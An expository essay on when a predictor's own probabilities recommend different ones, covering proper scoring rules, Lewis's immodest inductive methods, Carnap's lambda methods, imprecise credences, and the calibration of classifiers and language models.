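# When a Learned Predictor's Own Beliefs Recommend Different Beliefs

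## What it means for a prediction to recommend itself

A probabilistic predictor assigns probabilities to outcomes. For example, a weather forecaster gives a chance of rain, an image classifier gives a probability for each label, and a language model gives one for every possible next word. Statisticians grade such predictors with a loss, a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. Before the outcome is known, a predictor's probabilities can be used to estimate the loss of any forecast, including its own. The philosopher David Lewis called a method immodest if its own estimates rank it best, and the same test applies to trained models.

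Take a forecaster who says 70% for rain tomorrow, and ask which number 70% would advise. A common penalty is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Stating q costs (1−q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. For someone whose belief in rain is p, the expected cost is

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p(1−p) + (q−p)².

The term p(1−p) does not depend on the forecast. The term (q−p)² is the added loss from stating q instead of p, and it is zero only when q = p. A forecaster who believes 0.7 therefore has an expected loss of 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.25 for stating 0.9. Log loss, the usual training loss of language models, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Its expected value, −p log q − (1−p) log(1−q), is also lowest only when q = p.

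A belief "recommends" a forecast when that forecast has the lowest expected loss among those compared, calculated using the belief's probabilities. An outside observer can do this calculation. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, the philosopher James Joyce makes a similar point about people. He uses scores as a third party's tool for evaluating beliefs, rather than as an incentive, as when an employer docks a meteorologist's pay by the score. He denies that believers choose their beliefs in order to score well.

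### When 0.7 recommends certainty

A loss is proper if its expected value, computed from any probability, is lowest when the forecaster reports that probability. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents this as a game against Nature, in which a proper rule encourages the player to report honestly. Brier loss and log loss are both strictly proper.

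Many reasonable-looking losses are not proper. Absolute error, for example, is the distance between forecast and outcome. If a forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.7, the expected loss from reporting q is 0.7(1−q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. Reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42, while reporting certain rain has an expected loss of 0.30, so the belief recommends one that the forecaster does not hold. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that the best report under absolute error is 0 or 1, depending on which side of one half the belief falls. It also discusses the zero-one loss, which only counts whether the forecast was on the right side of one half. This loss is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 0.7 minimizes expected loss by reporting 0.7 but would do equally well by reporting 0.99.

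| Expected loss from a belief of 0.7 | State 0.6 | State 0.7 | State 0.9 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Log (natural) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.76 | infinite |
| Absolute error | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Zero-one | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Weighting can also make a proper loss improper. Brehmer and Gneiting's general rule for finding the best report under weighting is to multiply each outcome's probability by its weight and rescale. If errors on rainy days count double, the best report for someone who believes the probability of rain is 0.7 is 1.4/1.7, about 0.82. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) gives an extreme example in *Evidentialism and epistemic utilities*, using the proposition that having true beliefs has value. If the proposition is false, no belief about it has any such value, so only the case where it is true counts. Any credence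 (degree of belief) strictly between 0 and 1 therefore recommends certainty that it is true. Pruss thinks this improper score is still the right one for that proposition.

Philosophers who work with these scores mostly assume strict propriety, though the arguments for it are open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports Joyce's argument that every consistent set of probabilities is the only rational response to some evidence, such as learning that those probabilities are the objective chances. But if a measure is not strictly proper, there is some consistent set whose holder would expect an alternative to score at least as well, and so could rationally switch. Alan Hájek objects that some probabilities could hardly be objective chances. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* gives a more practical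 argument that a pragmatically rational agent will measure expected loss with a strictly proper rule, and that which rule the agent uses depends on the decisions it expects to face.

The developers of a trained model have already picked a loss, so much of this dispute matters only if someone grades the model by a different one. For example, a network trained on log loss but graded by absolute error will seem to recommend rounding all its probabilities to 0 or 1.

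### A false forecast recommends itself too

Any single output, read as a belief, recommends itself under a strictly proper loss, however false it is. The Brier calculation doesn't use the actual weather, so for any belief p, reporting p gives the lowest expected loss. If a forecaster gives rain a 1% chance in the middle of a monsoon, the expected Brier loss calculated from that belief is about 0.01 for reporting 1%, and higher for any other report.

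Having a low expected loss by one's own estimate is not a reason to become more confident. Someone who believes p expects a loss of p(1−p), which is 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.21 at 0.7, so people with extreme beliefs expect to do well. Pruss (2025) suggests that something like this may justify the pleasure people take in being confident. But the 0.09 is calculated from a belief of 0.9. Someone who believes 0.7 would expect a loss of 0.25 from predicting 0.9, which is worse than the 0.21 they expect from predicting 0.7.

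We need outcomes to tell whether the forecaster is any good. A predictor is calibrated if it is right as often as stated, so that events given 70% happen 70% of the time. Suppose it rains on only half of the days that get a 70% forecast. The average Brier loss on those days is 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.29, whereas a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects 0.21. This is the earlier formula with the observed frequency in place of the belief. Given that frequency, the best single forecast for those days is 0.5, which has an average loss of 0.25. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* recounts, Frank Ramsey had this idea in 1926. He considered a man who will always think the same way about yellow toadstools, and held that the man's best degree of belief that one is unwholesome is generally the proportion that are.

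Calibration alone is a weak virtue, since a forecaster can achieve it by announcing the long-run frequency of rain every morning. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in five small language models. The confidence that the models stated in words looked well calibrated because it clustered near their overall accuracy, but it did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones.

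### Where a recommendation to change can come from

There are three places to look, then, when someone says that a predictor's 0.7 ought to be another number.

The output itself may recommend the change. If the alternative is a fixed number, this happens only under an improper loss, at least when announcing the forecast does not affect the rain.

A system's other beliefs may recommend a different prediction. These beliefs include an average over several answers, an answer given after more reasoning, and a self-check, in which one asks a model whether its own answer is correct and reads off the probability it gives. Suppose the forecaster now answers 0.7, but its answers on five separate occasions average 0.6. If the probability is 0.6, the expected Brier loss is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.25 for stating 0.7. If it is 0.7, the expected losses are 0.22 and 0.21. Both numbers are immodest, since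 each minimizes the expected loss computed from it, so strict propriety cannot settle which deserves more trust.

The data may also recommend a different prediction, as when it rained on half the days. The evaluation then doesn't use the belief of 0.7, and someone who has the records makes the correction.

Whether a prediction recommends itself also depends on what the predictor could change it to. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 0.7 that it has rained, and a garden gauge shows 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't. Under the Brier loss, the predictor expects a loss of 0.21 from keeping 0.7 and a loss of 0 from the policy of stating whatever the gauge shows. But it expects a loss of 0.30 from stating 1 now and 0.70 from stating 0 now, both worse than keeping 0.7. A predictor can therefore expect to do better by adopting the result of some further process, such as more thought, without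 expecting any particular number to do better than its current one. Whether this counts as a failure of immodesty depends on which alternatives are allowed. *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* (2023) examines this dependence for sets of beliefs that cover different propositions.

### Two meanings of "modest"

Philosophers use "modest" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In the first, which is close to Lewis's, an agent is modest if it does not judge its own standards to be the best. Daoust uses a version of this sense in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, where immodest agents take their standards to be among the most truth-conducive available to them. He argues that modesty is permissible in some groups, such as juries. In the second sense, which many other writers use, an agent is modest if it is merely unsure whether its own probabilities are the right ones.

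A forecaster can be unsure of its own probabilities and still be immodest. Suppose it thinks the right probability of rain, given all the evidence, is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8. The average is 0.7, and its expected Brier loss is still 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.22 for stating either 0.6 or 0.8, so its doubt gives it no reason to state a different probability. From here on, this report keeps Lewis's sense of "immodest" and uses "self-doubting" to mean uncertain about one's own probabilities.

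### Whether a language model has a belief to evaluate

It is fairly clear whose belief a forecast of 0.7 expresses when a human makes it, but less clear when a language model does. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that scientists who ascribe degrees of confidence to these models generally mean it literally, that it is plausible but unproven that such states exist, and that the usual ways of measuring them may fail even if they do.

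Keeling and Street have different doubts about each way of measuring a model's confidence. If one asks the model for a percentage, the reply is randomly sampled, so a single reply may miss. If one asks a question many times and counts the answers, the spread depends on sampling settings that the user chose. Keeling and Street think that sampling at the settings used in training can fix this, but they still see no explanation of why the counts should track confidence. Using the model's output probabilities raises another problem, because they apply to words and confidence is in propositions. One might take the probability of "Yes" after a yes-or-no question, but "sure" also means yes. One might instead divide the total probability of affirmative words by that of affirmative and negative words combined, but this leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the question.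 Rewording the question also changes the numbers.

Another approach is to test whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict what it does, without examining its inner states. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) collected 16 kinds of output, including probabilities, bets and yes-or-no decisions, on up to 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They inferred one hidden number per case from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, this number ranked the held-out outputs correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the hidden number's predictive power.

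This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for strong models in simple decision problems, and a sceptic about machine minds can accept all of it. However, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' decisions in medical diagnosis carried information about the patient's true condition that their stated probabilities lacked, although the gap was small in the strongest models. The paper distinguishes an inaccurate belief held in good faith from a report that does not govern what the model does. Only the second is a reason to doubt that the stated probability is the model's belief.

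To ask whether a prediction recommends itself, we can define a model's belief as a probability that it outputs or that its behaviour implies, without making any claim about inner mental states. We still have to specify which probability we mean. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several on the same multiple-choice questions, using 23 open models. Output probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten sampled answers, verbal hedges such as "probably", and finally stated percentages. When a smaller group of models had to answer without options, verbal hedges did better than output probabilities.

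Even one kind of measurement can give very different numbers for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer of five open models fixed and changed only the text in front of it. The average probability per word-piece of the answer rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Kim and Kang point out that such a score need not be the probability that the answer is correct. If someone did read it that way for an answer with those two scores, each number would recommend itself under the Brier loss, and the expected loss calculated from either number would be 0.34 higher for reporting the other.

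## Lewis's test of inductive methods by their own estimates

A single forecast of 0.7 recommends itself under any strictly proper loss. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis asked the harder question of whether a whole method for forming beliefs also recommends itself. He defined an inductive method as a rule that takes any evidence and gives a degree of belief in any hypothesis. Someone who trusts a method can use it to estimate any quantity, such as the speed of a racehorse, by averaging the possible values, weighted by the method's probabilities. Accuracy is also a quantity, so they can use the method to estimate how accurate every method will be, including the one they trust.

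But different methods give different estimates. Lewis compares them to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. A reader must decide whose rankings to use before using them to choose a magazine.

In Lewis's definition, method C recommends method C′ if C's estimate of the accuracy of C′ is at least as high as its estimate for any rival. In symbols,

E_C(A(C′) | e) ≥ E_C(A(C″) | e) for every C″ in M,

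where M is the class of methods under comparison, A is the measure of accuracy and e is the total evidence. A method is immodest if it recommends itself. Ties count as a pass, and a change in M, A or e can change the verdict.

### Why trust requires immodesty

An immodest method can still be a bad one. Lewis borrows an example from the philosopher S. F. Barker, in which a crystal-gazer says she has investigated whether crystal-gazing is reliable by asking her crystal ball, which showed "Yes".

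The reverse argument is more persuasive. A method that is not immodest, by definition, estimates that some rival is more accurate. Someone who trusts the method and wants to be as accurate as possible should believe that estimate and switch to the rival. If the rival isn't immodest either, they should switch again, and so on until they reach an immodest method. Lewis therefore calls immodesty a necessary condition for stable trust.

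The argument assumes that the person is free to switch methods and cares only about their own accuracy. The juries for which Daoust defends modesty are a proposed exception, because their members have limited abilities and divide the work. But when someone chooses a method for their own use, it is hard to see what would justify keeping one that is less accurate than another by its own estimates.

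How much requiring immodesty helps in choosing a method depends on how many methods are immodest. If all of them are, the requirement rules out nothing.

### Carnap's imaginary observations

Lewis tried the test on a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described in 1952. Each has a number λ (lambda) that measures its caution. Suppose that things come in k kinds, and that a sample of s things contains s_i things of kind i. The λ-method adds λ imaginary observations to the sample, spread evenly over the kinds. The probability that the next thing is of kind i is then its frequency in the enlarged sample:

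(s_i + λ/k) / (s + λ).

If there are two kinds, red and blue, and a sample contains three red things and one blue, the probability that the next thing is red is 0.75 for λ = 0, 0.67 for λ = 2 and 0.51 for λ = 100. With λ = 0 there are no imaginary observations, so someone who has seen only one thing, a red one, is certain that the next will be red.

Carnap measured accuracy by squared error. The task is to estimate how common each kind is in a universe of N things after seeing t of them, and the score averages over the kinds and over all the samples of size t. If the true frequencies are r_i, Carnap's approximate formula for this average is

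[t(1 − Σr_i²) + λ²(Σr_i² − 1/k)] / [k(t + λ)²].

The term with t in front is the error from unrepresentative samples, and the term with λ² is the error from pulling every estimate towards an even split. A more cautious method, with a larger λ, has less of the first error and more of the second. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best λ, (1 − Σr_i²) / (Σr_i² − 1/k), whatever the value of t. This is 0 if everything in the universe is of one kind, and it grows without limit as the kinds approach equal numbers.

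Nobody choosing a method knows Σr_i², but any λ-method can estimate it. The formula is linear in Σr_i², so an estimate is all one needs to compute the expected error. This gives Lewis's equation (3), which says which λ′ a given λ recommends:

λ′ = (1 − E_λ[Σr_i² | e]) / (E_λ[Σr_i² | e] − 1/k).

### From two imaginary observations down to none

Suppose there are 16 things of two kinds, none yet observed. Σr_i² is the chance that two random draws with replacement match in kind. The draws pick the same thing, and so match, with probability 1/16. Otherwise, under λ = 2, they match with probability (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. The estimate of Σr_i² is therefore 1/16 + (15/16)(2/3) = 0.6875. Equation (3) then gives a λ of 0.3125/0.1875, or about 1.67, so λ = 2 recommends a slightly bolder method.

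For any λ, the same steps give a recommended value of 15λ/(16 + λ), which is smaller than λ for every positive λ. Someone who starts at 2 and keeps following the advice moves to 1.67, then 1.42, 1.22 and 1.06, reaching 0.54 after ten switches and 0.03 after fifty. The recommended value equals the current one only at λ = 0. But someone who uses λ = 0 is certain that any two things are of the same kind before seeing either.

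Lewis proved that this holds generally. Under Carnap's measure, exactly one λ is immodest on any given sample, and it is 0 whenever the sample is empty or contains only one kind. A mixed sample gives a more sensible value. For example, after three red things and one blue from the universe of 16, the immodest λ is about 4.2 by equation (3).

This result would have been remarkable if the immodest value were always reasonable, because it would settle how strongly to believe every proposition about the universe, given the sample. But Lewis thought λ = 0 was about as clearly unreasonable as any choice could be. If only immodest λ-methods are adequate, someone with an empty or uniform sample has no adequate method. He thought this worse than ordinary scepticism about induction, because it gives reasons against every method rather than just failing to give a reason for any. He kept the requirement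 of immodesty and blamed either the restriction to λ-methods or, as he preferred, Carnap's measure of accuracy.

### What went wrong with squared error

It seems odd that squared error would cause this drift, since the Brier loss is also a squared error and under it each individual forecast recommends itself. The drift nearly vanishes in large universes, which is a clue to its cause. With 1,024 things instead of 16, λ = 2 recommends λ = 1.994.

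Carnap's approximation explains this. His formula treats a method's estimate for the things outside the sample as if it were an estimate for the whole universe. Suppose the universe has 16 things and the sample is one red thing. Someone using λ = 2 expects two thirds of the other 15 things to be red, which makes 11 red things out of 16, or 0.6875. The formula treats their estimate as 0.667. The λ that gives 0.6875 for the things outside the sample is 1.67, which is the value that λ = 2 recommends, so the "bolder" method only corrects for the approximation.

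If the grading instead uses each method's actual estimate for the whole universe, every λ recommends itself when there is no evidence, because for every possible sample the believer's own average for the frequency has the lowest expected squared error. This conflicts with Lewis's remark that an exact expression, which Carnap had sent him privately, leads to the same unwelcome conclusion. Lewis does not print the expression.

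A separate problem arises once some evidence has come in. Suppose the first eight of the 16 things are all red. By equation (3), λ = 2 then recommends a λ of about 0.21, and removing the approximation for samples of one thing changes this only to 0.22. This happens because, under Carnap's measure, a person who has seen eight things still grades each λ on all samples of a given size, including samples of a single thing. That person thinks the universe is almost entirely red, so a method that leaps from one red thing to "nearly all red" will look good to them, although they would never use it on the evidence they have. If they graded each λ only on the estimate it gives from the eight red things, λ = 2 would recommend itself again.

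Lewis considered a change of this sort, averaging only over samples that contain the evidence already in hand. He asked, "Why care about error in cases we already know cannot arise?" He set the idea aside because he believed λ = 0 would still come out best when there was no evidence.

In *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* (1972), Spielman argued that Lewis had made a conceptual error in setting up his equations, and that correcting it makes all admissible λ-methods immodest and the test useless for choosing among them. Lewis replied in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974). He described Spielman's correction as disregarding accuracy in circumstances that the evidence rules out, and credited Spielman with a proof that any λ is then immodest on any evidence. He still maintained that immodesty seems to be a condition of stable trust.

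Spielman's correction leaves that claim alone. It only removes the hope that immodesty could pick out the right λ.

### Turning the test on the measure of accuracy

Lewis remarked in 1971 that if dropping Carnap's measure was an easy way out, that was itself a good reason to drop it. Later philosophers used immodesty mainly to rule out measures of accuracy. They start with beliefs that are clearly reasonable and reject any measure by which those beliefs would recommend different ones.

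Joyce adapts a version of the argument from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. A person's probabilities fix their best estimates of everything, including how good various sets of beliefs are. If those estimates favour some other set of beliefs, the person has a reason, from their own beliefs, not to rely on what they now believe. Joyce compares this to Moore's paradox, the oddity of believing "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining". Gibbard adds that such a person could not sensibly use their probabilities to decide what to do. Joyce calls the reason to change one's mind only prima facie, since people have other reasons for belief too.

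In one family of measures, the loss is the distance between belief and truth raised to a power z. The argument excludes every measure in this family except the Brier loss (z = 2), the only one under which every belief recommends itself. For a belief of 0.7, the best report is 0.84 if z is 1.5 and 0.60 if z is 3, so powers below 2 favour exaggeration and powers above 2 favour hedging. When z is 1 or less, the best report is certainty.

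Under absolute error, where z = 1, even an impossible belief about a fair die can have a lower loss than the correct one. Whichever face comes up, someone who gives each face a probability of 1/6 has an average loss of 10/36 per face, while someone who is certain that no face will come up has an average loss of 6/36.

Joyce admits that the argument has no force for someone who won't agree that any particular uncertain belief is rational, but 1/6 for each face of a fair die is about as safe an example as possible. The philosopher Patrick Maher nevertheless rejects the requirement and defends absolute error as a natural measure, like a teacher's averaging of marks. Joyce replies that what is natural varies from case to case. Archery, for instance, is scored by straight-line distance from the centre of a round target, not by the sum of the vertical and horizontal misses.

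Immodesty is also weaker than strict propriety, as Pérez Carballo points out in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*. Immodesty requires only that a person's present beliefs do best by that person's present measure. Someone who believed 0.7 today and 0.4 tomorrow could be immodest on both days by using a different measure on each. Strict propriety requires a single measure that works for every set of probabilities, and deriving it from immodesty takes a further premise, such as that only one measure is acceptable.

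Philosophers are still debating cases in which people distrust their own rules of belief. *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (Christensen 2026) discusses the proposal that someone may rationally lose confidence in an account of rational belief and still believe as it prescribes. Many philosophers reject this combination, but others defend it, at least for a person who rationally sees their own beliefs as more accurate. On that view, recommending oneself could partly replace confidence in one's rules.

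### Beliefs that are ranges

Some philosophers, including Joyce, think that limited evidence can justify a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, and you know only that at least three are red. This evidence doesn't favour 0.5 over 0.6 as the probability of drawing a red ball, so perhaps the right belief is the whole interval from 0.3 to 1.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, prove that such beliefs cannot all be strictly immodest under any reasonable numerical measure of accuracy. Strict immodesty means that a rational person finds no belief rational except their own. The proof generalizes a result by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. For a single proposition, the reason is roughly that an interval has two ends, which can move independently, but its loss if the proposition is true is one number. If that loss changes smoothly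 with the interval, some different intervals must have the same loss. Of two such intervals, one must do at least as well as the other if the proposition is false, and they do equally well if it is true. Whoever holds the other interval therefore cannot regard their own belief as the only rational one.

At least one of these assumptions must be given up. Letting the measure be discontinuous would help only if it were discontinuous almost everywhere, and allowing infinite losses wouldn't help. Joyce would give up the idea that a single number can always express the accuracy of an imprecise belief. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would weaken strict immodesty to a "mild" version, in which a rational person must find their own belief rational but may find others rational too. This is closer to Lewis's 1971 view, which allowed ties. They rightly point out that the comparison with Moore's paradox supports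 only the mild version, since a belief undermines itself if it rates a rival higher than itself, but not if it rates them equally.

The mild version also has a drawback. Under further plausible conditions, any mildly immodest measure must treat each interval as if it were one precise number inside it. If the measure uses the midpoint, for example, someone who has no idea whether a coin will land heads, and whose belief is the whole interval from 0 to 1, gets the same score as someone who has tossed it dozens of times and believes 0.5. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this because the two people differ in the quality of their evidence, and they see no reason why a measure of accuracy should reflect that.

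### Rivals with fewer opinions, or more

These comparisons are all between beliefs about the same propositions. But a chemist who thinks she would be better off with no opinions about phlogiston, the substance early chemists believed burning materials released, seems to be in much the same trouble as one who thinks her probabilities should be different. Pérez Carballo therefore asks whether a belief could recommend itself over every rival, including those about more or fewer questions.

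Under the Brier loss, a forecaster who gives rain 0.7 and dry weather 0.3 expects a loss of 0.21 on each, for a total of 0.42. A second person has no opinion about rain and is certain only that it will either rain or not. This person's loss is 0, so the forecaster's belief recommends having no opinion about rain.

Other strictly proper measures, such as the spherical score, reverse the problem. The spherical score is a reward, so higher is better. In the form that Pérez Carballo uses, the forecaster expects 1.52 from keeping the opinion about rain and 1 from dropping it. But the person without an opinion has a reason to acquire one. If they adopted 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for dry weather, they would score 1.41 whether or not it rained, instead of the 1 they get now.

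Pérez Carballo's theorems show that no choice of measure avoids this problem. When rival beliefs concern questions on which a person has no probabilities, the rivals may have only a range of expected scores, from a worst case to a best case. No measure lets every belief strictly beat all its rivals when the rivals get their best-case scores, and no continuous measure does so even when they get their worst-case scores. If ties are allowed, the logarithmic score protects a belief against rivals with more opinions, but not against rivals with fewer. He leaves open whether some weaker principle, restricted to certain sets of questions, could avoid both problems.

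## A classifier trained on a proper loss

Suppose a classifier gives each X-ray a probability of showing a fracture, and 60% of the X-rays it rates at 0.7 show one. Changing the rating of these X-rays to 0.6 would lower their average Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.24. But if we calculate the expected loss using the classifier's own probability of 0.7, the same change would raise it from 0.21 to 0.22, so the classifier's belief recommends staying at 0.7.

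Training may not have made this correction already, even though it uses the data rather than the classifier's opinion of itself. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that optimizing a proper loss does not guarantee calibration in general. The predictor that states the true probabilities is calibrated and has the lowest expected proper loss of all possible predictors, but training searches a limited family that rarely includes it. Many practitioners still expect training to produce calibrated probabilities. For example, the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, claims that logistic regression does so by default because it directly optimizes log loss.

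### Calibration as the absence of an easy correction

A post-processing rule replaces each of a predictor's outputs with another number without using the input. For example, it might replace every prediction of 0.7 with 0.6. Błasiok and colleagues first prove that, under any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing rule lowers its expected loss.

The proof groups cases by the predictor's output v. If the predictor is calibrated, a fraction v of the cases in each group are positive, so v is the best single number to give for that group. A rule that uses only the output must give every case in the group the same number, so it cannot do better. If the predictor is not calibrated, the fraction of positives differs from v for some outputs, and replacing v with the actual fraction lowers the loss because the loss is strictly proper. A forecaster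 who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated, so no such rule can lower their loss.

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) use the same idea to split the loss into two parts, for any number of classes. The calibration error is the part that the best post-processing rule would remove, and the refinement error is the part that would remain. For the X-rays rated at 0.7, the average Brier loss of 0.25 consists of 0.01 calibration error and 0.24 refinement error.

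### How much a gentle rule can gain

No real predictor is perfectly calibrated, so a useful theorem has to cover predictors that are nearly calibrated. It also shouldn't assume too much about what training achieves. An arbitrary rule for adjusting outputs could turn 0.700 into 0.1 and 0.701 into 0.9, and there is little reason to expect a neural network to have learned such an abrupt change. Błasiok and colleagues therefore consider only gentle rules, which add a correction η(v) to each output v, with the corrections for any two outputs differing by no more than the outputs do. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that any gentle rule can achieve.

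They compare this gap with the smooth calibration error, a measure that Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced in 2008:

smCE(f) = max over η of E[(y − f(x)) η(f(x))].

Here f(x) is the output for input x, y is the outcome (0 or 1), and η is any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than its input. One can think of η as weights chosen, using only the outputs, to make the predictor's errors add up instead of cancelling. If the predictor is perfectly calibrated, the errors cancel for any choice of weights, so the smooth calibration error is zero.

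The main theorem says that

smCE(f)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 smCE(f).

So a predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no gentle rule can improve it much. If a classifier gives every X-ray a 0.7 probability of showing a fracture and 60% do, the smooth calibration error is 0.1 and the gap is 0.01, the square of that error.

The proof for squared loss is short. Adding a correction η to the outputs changes the expected loss by

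−2E[(y − f)η] + E[η²].

The first term can lower the loss by at most twice the smooth calibration error, and the second can only raise it, which gives the upper bound. The lower bound uses the smaller correction βη, where η is any allowed choice of weights and β = E[(y − f)η]. This changes the loss by −2β² + β²E[η²]. Since η² is at most 1, the loss falls by at least β². If the correction pushes an output below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the boundary only brings it closer to the outcome. Choosing the weights that make β largest lowers the loss by at least smCE(f)².

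With log loss, the gap can be arbitrarily large even when the smooth calibration error is small. Suppose half of the cases have a 10% chance of being positive and half have a 90% chance, but the predictor gives the first half a probability near 0 and the second half a probability near 1. As these predictions approach 0 and 1, the smooth calibration error approaches 0.05, but the gap grows without limit because the predictor sometimes assigns almost no probability to the actual outcome. Błasiok and colleagues solve this by applying the corrections to the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which a network normally computes just before converting them to a probability. They use a matching version of the smooth calibration error, and the gap then lies between twice the square of that error and four times the error.

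Because smooth calibration error considers only gentle rules, it can miss large improvements that an abrupt rule would make. For example, a classifier that outputs 0.51 for every fracture and 0.49 for every healthy bone has a smooth calibration error of about 0.005, since it would be perfectly calibrated if it always output 0.5. But an abrupt rule that turns 0.51 into 1 and 0.49 into 0 would remove its loss entirely. A more common measure, the expected calibration error, averages the distance between each output and the frequency of positives at that output. It is 0.49 for this classifier, but would fall to 0 if every output moved by 0.01 to 0.5. This instability is a good reason to prefer the smooth measure, which is, up to a constant factor, the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor.

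In *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) show that, however small the smooth calibration error, there are predictors whose expected loss under some proper loss is 1 but would fall to 0 if an abrupt rule were applied to their outputs. The zero-one loss gives a simple example. A classifier that outputs 0.49 for every fracture and 0.51 for every healthy bone is on the wrong side of one half every time, so its loss is 1, and swapping the two numbers reduces the loss to 0. Gopalan and colleagues also prove that adding a little random noise to the outputs restores a guarantee. Once the noise has blurred 0.49 and 0.51 together, no rule that uses only the noisy outputs can reduce the expected loss much, under any bounded proper loss.

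### Logistic regression on two overlapping groups

Logistic regression can fail even the gentle test. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, each case has a single measurement x. Half of the cases are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability that a case is positive is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

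Logistic regression can't represent a step function because it makes the log-odds a straight line in x. Training sets only the line's slope and intercept. Here, an intercept of 0 and a slope of about 1.45 give the lowest expected log loss.

| Measurement x | True probability | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

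When this predictor outputs 0.79, it is right half the time. The best post-processing rule replaces any output between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5, anything higher with 1, and anything lower with 0. This cuts the log loss from 0.42 to 0.35. The rule jumps abruptly between these values, but a gentle correction to the log-odds would also capture some of the gain.

Training had unlimited data and found the global minimum of a strictly proper loss, but the resulting predictor is still miscalibrated because the corrected predictor is outside the family. The family does contain a perfectly calibrated predictor, the one with slope 0 that always predicts 0.5, but its log loss is 0.69, so training moves away from it. Decision trees don't have this problem. A tree sorts cases into leaves and gives each leaf a number, so applying any post-processing rule just changes those numbers and produces another tree.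 If training finds the best numbers, the tree is calibrated on the data it was trained to fit.

### Why a deep network might escape

Deep networks are between these two. They can't represent every rule, but a few extra layers can represent a gentle one. Błasiok and colleagues offer three reasons why training might then leave no such rule to find, each with a different mix of proof and conjecture.

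One explanation is that if a simple correction could noticeably lower a leading model's loss, engineers would already have added a layer or two and retrained. The paper turns this into an algorithm that keeps enlarging the model by a fixed amount until doing so lowers the loss by less than some threshold α. Since the squared loss starts no higher than 1, the algorithm must stop within 1/α rounds, and the paper proves that the final model has a post-processing gap of at most α. The proof assumes that one can find the best model of each size. It is a conjecture that engineers come close to this in practice.

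Training may also penalize complexity. Suppose it minimizes the squared loss plus λ times a measure of complexity, that applying a gentle rule adds at most 1 to the complexity, and that the corrected model is still in the family. If a gentle rule lowered the loss by more than λ, training would have produced the corrected model instead, because its total would be lower. The gap is therefore at most λ, and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. With λ = 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01. This result is also proved, but ordinary training includes no such explicit penalty. Many theorists suspect that it behaves as though it did, but nobody has identified the penalty.

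The last reason concerns the optimizer, usually stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on small batches of data. A gentle correction may be easy for the optimizer to make in a deep enough network. If so, it would have made the correction by the end of training. Błasiok and colleagues call this conjecture "informal and speculative" and prove nothing about it.

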